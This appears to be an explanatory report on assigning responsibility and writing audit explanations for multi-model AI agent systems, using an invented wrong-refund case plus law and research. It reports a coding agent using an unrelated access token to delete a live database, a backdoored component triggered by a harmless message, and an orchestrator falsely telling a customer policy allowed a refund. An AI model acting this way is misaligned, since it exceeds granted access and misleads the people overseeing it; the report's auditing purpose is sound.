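| Other changes needed (k) | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley shares are the same in both versions because they have to add up to the total effect, which is one refund. The degrees don't have to, and they add up to 2 when both causes are necessary. This makes them more useful for planning a repair. A degree of 1 means that fixing that cause alone would have prevented the refund, and a degree of 1/2 means the retailer would have had to fix something else too. Shares are better for dividing a bill, since they have to add up to $240.

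The invented reruns are closer to the first version. Removing the note prevented 60 of the 90 refunds, and replacing the policy prevented 70. If neither change ever causes a refund that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the note was a but-for cause of about 67% of the refunds, and the policy was a but-for cause of about 78%. Nobody can tell from the reruns whether either was a but-for cause of the original refund.

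Chockler and Halpern's measure also seems to fit ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted the responsibility people assigned to each player better than either a simple but-for test or a measure based on how far the player's count was from the truth. However, the players did not have job descriptions, which matter a great deal in an organisation.

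### What a component was supposed to do

Failing to act can be a cause. Halpern imagines a patient who stays ill because his doctor forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the hospital's 100 doctors could have treated him, but we blame only the one assigned to him. To get this result, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. It is normal for doctors to treat their own patients and unusual to treat someone else's.

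In the refund case, the payment tool could have compared the delay with the policy, but nobody had built it to do so. If the retailer had told the orchestrator to confirm that a rule was in force before paying, the orchestrator's failure to check would count as a cause. The orchestrator might even bear more responsibility than the subagent that made the error. Chen and colleagues assign responsibility this way when a verifier misses a mistake it was supposed to catch.

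Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build roles into their method by asking four questions from negligence law. What was the component's duty? Did it breach that duty? Did the breach make a difference? What harm followed? Here are the first three for the refund, with plausible duties:

| Component | Duty | Breach? | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Return documents that match the search | No | Yes |
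| Subagent | Report the rule in force | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Answer the customer's question | Yes | Yes |
| Payment tool | Pay what the orchestrator requests | No | Yes |

All four components contributed to the outcome, but only two breached a duty. Without the third column, the payment tool would appear as much at fault as the subagent.

Du and Chen describe a malicious component that can exploit that weakness. It behaves well until it receives a particular harmless message, then causes damage. The sender of that message becomes a but-for cause, with a degree of 1. A replay would confirm this, because removing the message prevents the harm. Requiring a breach before assigning responsibility protects the sender, who did nothing wrong.

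Du and Chen tested the method on teams of models solving school mathematics problems with planted faults. An "aggregator" had a duty to combine three solvers' answers properly. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so naming only one culprit would have missed the other. The figure is high partly because the aggregator was given a duty that would have caught the error, which makes its failure a cause. In another test, they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard for a breach, and the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A retailer that wants to assign responsibility to components should therefore write down their duties before anything goes wrong.

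They also gave language-model judges simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. The judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". The main model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, but anyone using a model to assign fault should test it on some cases where nobody is to blame.

### Blame and what could have been known

A person can cause harm without any way of foreseeing it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility, given what the person believed before acting:

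blame = Σ P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

The sum covers every situation s that the person considered possible, and P(s) is its probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

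Suppose the employee who left the old policy in the retailer's library thought there was a 20% chance that the subagent would use it and cause a wrong refund, and that otherwise it would do no harm. The employee's degree of blame is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If one routine test search would have shown the old policy near the top of the results, the employee should have put the chance much higher, perhaps at 90%, and the degree of blame rises to 0.9.

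Much of a real dispute would be about which of these numbers to use. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if it is judged by what the doctor knew, but a lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known. In the refund case, blame similarly depends on the information each model had. The subagent had both policies in its context, while the orchestrator had no sign of the 14-day rule. But the orchestrator did have the customer's question, so its payment of a refund nobody had requested is harder to excuse.

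Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral responsibility. A component's scores are best used as a guide to repairs. The retailer has to look at the people and firms behind the harm to decide who is accountable for it.

### Many hands

Parties in at least five roles might have to answer for a decision like the refund. One firm can fill several of these roles, and the retailer may well fill three.

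| Party | Its contribution to the refund |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that dropped one of two conflicting policies |
| Scaffold builder | Put the memory note in the context and built no check on payments |
| Deploying firm | Let the system pay $240 without approval |
| Owner of the data or tool | Left the old policy in the library |
| User | Asked where the order was |

When many parties contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from April 2026. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its credentials. While searching for a fix, it found an access token for the firm's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Anthropic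 had made the model, Cursor had made the coding tool, PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider had accepted a token that could delete everything.

One reply is that adding contributors doesn't necessarily dilute responsibility. If the deletion needed all four contributions, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Responsibility is diluted only when contributions are redundant, as in the 11–0 vote. This answers the claim that a contribution was too small to matter, but it doesn't determine who pays, which someone still has to decide.

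Another reply is to assign responsibilities before anything happens. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how. The code concerns systemic risks at model developers, but a retailer could do the same on a small scale by naming one owner each for the policy library, the memory store and the payment limit.

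### The nearest human

Responsibility may instead fall on one person who had little control. Suppose the retailer has a clerk approve each refund after reading a one-line summary, such as "9 days late, refunds allowed after 7". The clerk's approval would be a but-for cause of the payment, and the clerk would be the only person named in the record. But the summary gave the clerk no reason to suspect anything, so the degree of blame would be low. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control when the evidence is wrong or arrives after the action.

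Users can also be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault in a case about a leaked manuscript. Three of them assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the firm that deployed the AI system, 35% to the user and 15% to the system itself. A court can't collect damages from software, so someone else has to absorb that 15%. If the deployer does, its share rises to 55%. If a juror instead rescales the other shares to total 100%, the victim's share becomes about 12%, the deployer's 47% and the user's 41%. The user then pays more, and the victim recovers less, because of fault the juror had attributed to the system.

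Some writers place the final responsibility on users. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the end user is responsible for having used the chain of services. This is reasonable for a retailer that chose its software, but much less reasonable for a customer who only wanted to find a parcel. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives a good reason to limit the argument. If a developer's design prevents users from seeing what subagents do, the users' failure to step in is a foreseeable result of that design and shouldn't release the developer from liability.

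Firms can also rely less on human approval. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which an agent could issue only refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and code outside the model blocked a $40 one. A similar limit would have blocked the $240 payment, and whoever set the limit would be responsible for it.

### What courts, regulators and legislatures have decided

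Most recent decisions and proposals put responsibility on the firm that deploys the system. They build on two 2024 cases that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court let a plaintiff pursue a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, so a vendor may also be held responsible.

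In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The case concerned false statements, not payments, but a court is unlikely to be more lenient with a firm whose own agent has paid out money.

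Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission considers companies liable under consumer-protection law for their agents' actions. Zweifel-Keegan adds that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended on 24 November 2026 that the law be able to hold people and companies accountable when agents carry out tasks that those people or companies would otherwise do. The recommendation is not yet law.

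England has no special liability law for AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* set out how existing private law applies to accidental harm. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it concludes that contract and tort law will govern most cases. The final version also discusses non-delegable duties, which a firm still owes after giving the work to someone else. The statement is guidance for courts and businesses, not legislation.

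In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back. However, the EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

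Under that directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money. It would therefore not help the retailer recover $240 from a vendor.

The law is less settled when an agent does something its operator neither wanted nor authorised. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, finds no clear answer when agents break into other firms' systems. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The refund is an easier case, because the retailer had authorised its system to issue refunds.

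### The refund under two contracts

Between two firms, a contract can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose an outside vendor runs the policy subagent and the retailer runs everything else. Here are two invented contracts:

| | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's promise | None about accuracy | To report only rules in force |
| Retailer's promise | To check every rule before paying | To answer for the effects of its own memory notes |
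| Rule for losses | The retailer bears them | Each side pays according to its measured share |
| Vendor pays | $0 | $134.12 |
| Retailer bears | $240 | $105.88 |

Contract A resembles the terms that ActuIA describes for JPMorgan's AI agent, which make the client bear the agent's losses. Under Contract A, the retailer would have no claim even though the subagent had both policies and reported the wrong one.

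Contract B uses the Shapley shares from the reruns, 47.5 for the old policy and 37.5 for the memory note, which total 85. The retailer had left the old policy in the library, but the vendor had promised to identify the rule in force, so the contract assigns that share to the vendor. The vendor's part is therefore 47.5/85 of $240, or about $134. The vendor could fairly object that the difference between the shares might be due to chance and propose $120 each. Running 400 tests to settle a $14 difference would not be worthwhile, but it might be if the two firms had several thousand wrong refunds to settle.

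The customer signed neither contract, so the retailer has to deal with the customer directly. Whether the retailer can recover the $240 depends on its terms of sale and the local law on mistaken payments. The customer has a message from the retailer's system confirming that policy allowed the refund, and after *Moffatt* the retailer would be unwise to argue that the chatbot was responsible for the message.

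## Writing the explanation and judging whether it is good enough

So far the customer's only explanation is the message at step 7, which wrongly says that policy allowed the refund. The retailer now has the evidence to write a better one, but a version that suits the customer won't satisfy an auditor. Shi and DiFranzo describe what different readers need. An auditor needs the sources of the information, the policy versions and the permissions. A user needs a clear account of what the system did and what they can still change. Someone else affected by an action may need only the part that involved them, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a mistake corrected. Every version should carry the same action identifier, which in the refund case could be the trace identifier run-5521, so that a complaint and an audit refer to the same event.

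### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains duties to log and to explain. The GDPR, its data-protection law, contains an older right to an explanation. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | When it applies | What it would probably mean for a system of several models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: record events automatically | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Logs have to cover every component, including a vendor's |
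| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6): keep logs for at least six months | The same dates | The firms have to agree who keeps which logs |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain an individual decision | On paper, since 2 August 2026 | The deploying firm explains the whole system's role |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explain the logic of an automated decision | Already in force | The account covers the rules and data the system really used |
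| US banking guidance SR 26-2 | Since 17 April 2026 | Nothing, because it leaves agentic AI out |

The logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which are AI in certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Ren and colleagues say the logs must be kept for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives the same minimum for deployers, the firms that use the systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to the dates in the table.

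The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which isn't listed in the postponement. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, so formally the right already applies. But a deployer could argue that it owes no explanation yet, because Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that the legislators listed the parts they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply.

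The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a firm couldn't send the person to the vendor that ran one of its subagents. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that would have deployers explain decisions without waiting for a request and let people complain if the explanation is inadequate.

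A refund assistant is almost certainly not on the Annex III list. The retailer must still follow the Act's transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Those rules require the retailer to make clear that the customer is dealing with AI, but not to explain the refund decision.

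The GDPR is more likely to matter. In C-203/22, a phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) says a detailed description of every step isn't enough either, so the retailer couldn't comply by sending the customer the trace. The explanation should be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz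 notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

This right also depends on a significant effect, which a refund paid by mistake may not have. An automated refusal, or an automated demand for the money back, would be a stronger case. If the right did apply, sending the customer the 14-day policy would not satisfy the words "actually applied", because the system had applied a 7-day rule and been influenced by a memory note. The retailer also could not refuse to discuss the note simply because it was based on other customers' conversations. It would have to give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. The same procedure covers trade secrets, such as a vendor's instructions to the subagent.

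American banks have less guidance. On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 from the Federal Reserve and a matching bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used since 2011. Ren and colleagues report that neither document covers generative or agentic AI, which the regulators treat as new and fast-changing. A bank with a similar refund system would have to rely on its wider risk controls. British and Canadian principles do cover AI models that inform business decisions, but Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents or a way for examiners to test an agent's account of its own decisions. Firms therefore have to set much of the standard themselves.

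### Turning a trace into an account

The writer first has to decide which contrast to explain. Why the system paid instead of saying where the parcel was is mostly about the memory note, which encouraged refunds, while why it paid instead of refusing is mostly about the 7-day rule. The invented rerun results include only the number of refunds, so they can't confirm this. To test it, the retailer would have to record what the system did in the reruns where it didn't pay.

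Every sentence then needs a record that the reader can open and a label for how the writer knows it. "Observed" and "inferred" mean the same as in the provenance graph, and "tested" means that somebody changed a suspected cause and reran the system. For example, the claim that the subagent received the 14-day policy is observed, because the search log shows it. The claim that the 7-day sentence came from the old policy is inferred, and the claim that the memory note made a refund more likely is tested. If the evidence can't settle something the reader would expect to learn, the explanation should include it and label it "unknown".

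Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, automate part of this work:

1. The software converts the trace into a sequence of actions and observations, keeping the agent's own text separate from what tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. At each step, a model judges from the agent's next action whether it is treating a requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence, and has to point to a place in the trace for each claim.
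4. Ordinary code discards claims with invalid pointers, then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
5. A model writes the explanation using only the resulting report.

The comparison in step 4 uses three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent acted as if the requirement was settled, whether its own text supported that, and whether a tool's output supported it. Four of the eight combinations are mismatches. In one, called "ungrounded", the agent treated the requirement as settled without any evidence. In the other three, the agent had evidence from its own text, a tool's output or both, but didn't act on it.

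Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with web search and other tools. They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The first used a single prompt to produce the whole report, which then went through step 5. The second used a single prompt to explain the trace directly.

| | Full method | Report from one prompt | Explanation from one prompt |
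|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with no usable output after 20 attempts | 0 | 14 | 99 |
| Match with a report written by a person (0 to 1) | 0.816 | 0.061 | n/a |
| Explanations that people rated good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The last two rows come from 32 traces of 12 questions. One wrong detail makes a whole entry count as wrong, so 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the text was false. A stronger model might narrow the gap, and some of the 99 failures happened because the trace was too long for the model's context. Even so, the difference is large, and the full method lost only one of 104 paired comparisons with direct explanation.

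People judged 90% of the explanations in the middle column faithful to the reports they were based on, although those reports were mostly wrong. Citing a summary is therefore not enough, and each sentence has to be traceable to the original record.

A second model was a poor judge of overall quality. It approved 83% of the directly written explanations, compared with 22% approved by people. It was much better at checking faithfulness against the full method's reports, catching 14 of the 16 explanations that people found unfaithful to the trace. A retailer could use a model to compare claims with records, but should leave the overall verdict to a person.

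"Faithful" here means true to the trace, so an explanation could score perfectly and still miss what influenced the decision. This method would also have difficulty with the refund case. The version that Vineis and colleagues tested takes its requirements from the user's initial goal, and this customer wanted only to know where a parcel was. The report would correctly show that the question went unanswered, but it would have no entry for whether the order qualified for a refund. Another version can add requirements during the run, but it would probably mark the refund requirement as supported by outside evidence, because the 7-day sentence came back to the orchestrator like any tool result. In a system of several models, the software has to treat one model's message to another as a claim and find the document behind it.

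### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor would, by where it came from, how it was checked and who could have altered it. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Level | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | The message that policy allows the refund |
| Internal records | The log of the subagent's search |
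| Repeating or stress-testing the decision | The reruns with and without the memory note |
| Inspecting the model | None yet: a probe could supply some |
| Confirmation from outside the firm | The payment provider's record of the $240 |

The same item can have different ranks depending on the claim it supports. The 7-day sentence in the log is an internal record of what the subagent wrote, but only a model's statement about the policy. Ren and colleagues also treat any record as the agent's own statement if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed the record is.

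This ranking measures independence, not relevance. The payment provider can prove that $240 left the account but can't explain why. The reruns rank lower, yet they are the best evidence about the cause. An investigator should therefore look for the strongest evidence on each point instead of giving the whole account one grade.

Ren and colleagues propose that any model drafting the account should have read-only access to the records and come from a different model family than the one under review. Every finding would cite its records and their level, and a person would check those records instead of relying on the draft's summary. They haven't yet tested this arrangement.

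### The refund, explained twice

Here is the customer's version. The customer would receive only the first column, and the retailer would keep the rest.

| What the customer reads | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| You asked where your order was, and our automated system refunded you $240 without answering. | Observed | Conversation log; payment provider's record |
| This was our mistake: your order was 9 days late, and our policy allows refunds after 14 days. | Inferred | Order database compared with the current policy |
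| The system relied on an old policy that allowed refunds after 7 days. | Inferred and tested | Search log and both policies; 90 refunds in 100 reruns with the old policy, 20 without |
| A stored note that customers had liked earlier refunds also made it more likely to pay. | Tested | 90 refunds in 100 reruns with the note, 30 without |
| The only personal data it used to decide were your message and your order record. | Observed | Saved contexts of both models |
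| No member of staff approved the refund. | Observed | No approval in the records |
| We do not yet know where your parcel is. | Unknown | No location in the records of the run |
| We will write to you before taking any money back. | Promise | Needs a manager's agreement |
| To challenge this explanation, ask for a member of staff and quote run-5521. | Promise | Needs a named contact |

The letter doesn't mention an orchestrator or a subagent, because the customer can't do anything with that information. It includes two promises about what happens next. Public accounts of agents often leave this out. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear description of how to reverse or repair an action in only 2 of the 63 papers and documents they examined.

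The auditor's version needs identifiers and evidence levels. Its span numbers follow the order of the trace, with the orchestrator's own span as 00.

| Finding | Mark | Evidence and level |
|---|---|---|
| Run-5521 paid the customer $240. | Observed | Payment provider's record (outside confirmation) |
| The payment broke the policy in force, because the order was 5 days short of the threshold. | Inferred | Order database; document 87 (internal records) |
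| The subagent retrieved documents 41 and 87 but reported only a 7-day rule. | Observed | Spans 04 and 05 (internal records) |
| The rule came from document 41, which a later policy had replaced. | Inferred | Document 41 compared with span 05; library's version dates (internal records) |
| The old policy and the memory note each made a refund more likely. | Tested | 100 reruns per condition: 90 refunds unaltered, 20 with the policy replaced, 30 without the note, 5 with both changes (repeated decision) |
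| The payment tool did not check the delay, and nobody approved the payment. | Observed | Tool's code; no approval in the records (internal records) |
| The orchestrator told the customer that policy allowed the refund and did not mention the note. | Observed | Span 10 (the agent's own statement, and false about the policy) |
| Why the subagent left out document 87. | Unknown | No record explains the omission |
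| Whether this run would have ended differently without the note or the old policy. | Unknown | The reruns give only rates |

This version would be too long and technical to meet the Court's standard for an explanation to the customer. The letter does not mention the subagent's omission, which the auditor needs to know about to ask who was responsible for the subagent's instructions.

### Three tests before the account goes out

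The retailer can test whether the account predicts what happens when a named cause changes. For the refund, that means running the new test of the two-cause account, in which the subagent's answer becomes "refunds are allowed after 14 days" and the account predicts about 20 refunds in 100. Two sets of 100 reruns with the same true rate of 20% will usually differ by less than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.11

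or 11 refunds. A result between 9 and 31 would therefore be consistent with the account, and a result of 5 would count against it.

The account also has to fit what happens when the system is rerun on the same inputs. Ren and colleagues cite *Replayable Financial Agents*, which reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times and found that frontier models were only 50–96% repeatable. The unaltered refund system paid in 90 of 100 reruns, so the decision was typical of the system. In the other 10, it didn't pay even though the note and the old policy were both present. The account passes because it says that the note and the policy made a refund more likely, but "the old policy caused the refund" would claim too much. The retailer should also have someone else write an account from the same records. If the two accounts name different causes, at least one writer has gone beyond the evidence.

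The last test is whether evidence outside the agent's control supports the account. Ren and colleagues would not approve any stage of an agent's work based only on the agent's own report. The retailer can apply this test by deleting every claim that depends on trusting a model's output and seeing what remains. The refund account loses almost nothing, because the policies, the order database, the payment provider's record and the reruns support its main findings. The account would fail the test if the models could edit the trace or the policy library, so the retailer also has to check the models' permissions.

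Only the prediction test remains to be run. If it produced only 5 refunds, the auditor's version would need another finding about what happens between the library and the orchestrator. The customer's letter could stay the same, because it doesn't describe how the old rule reached the orchestrator.
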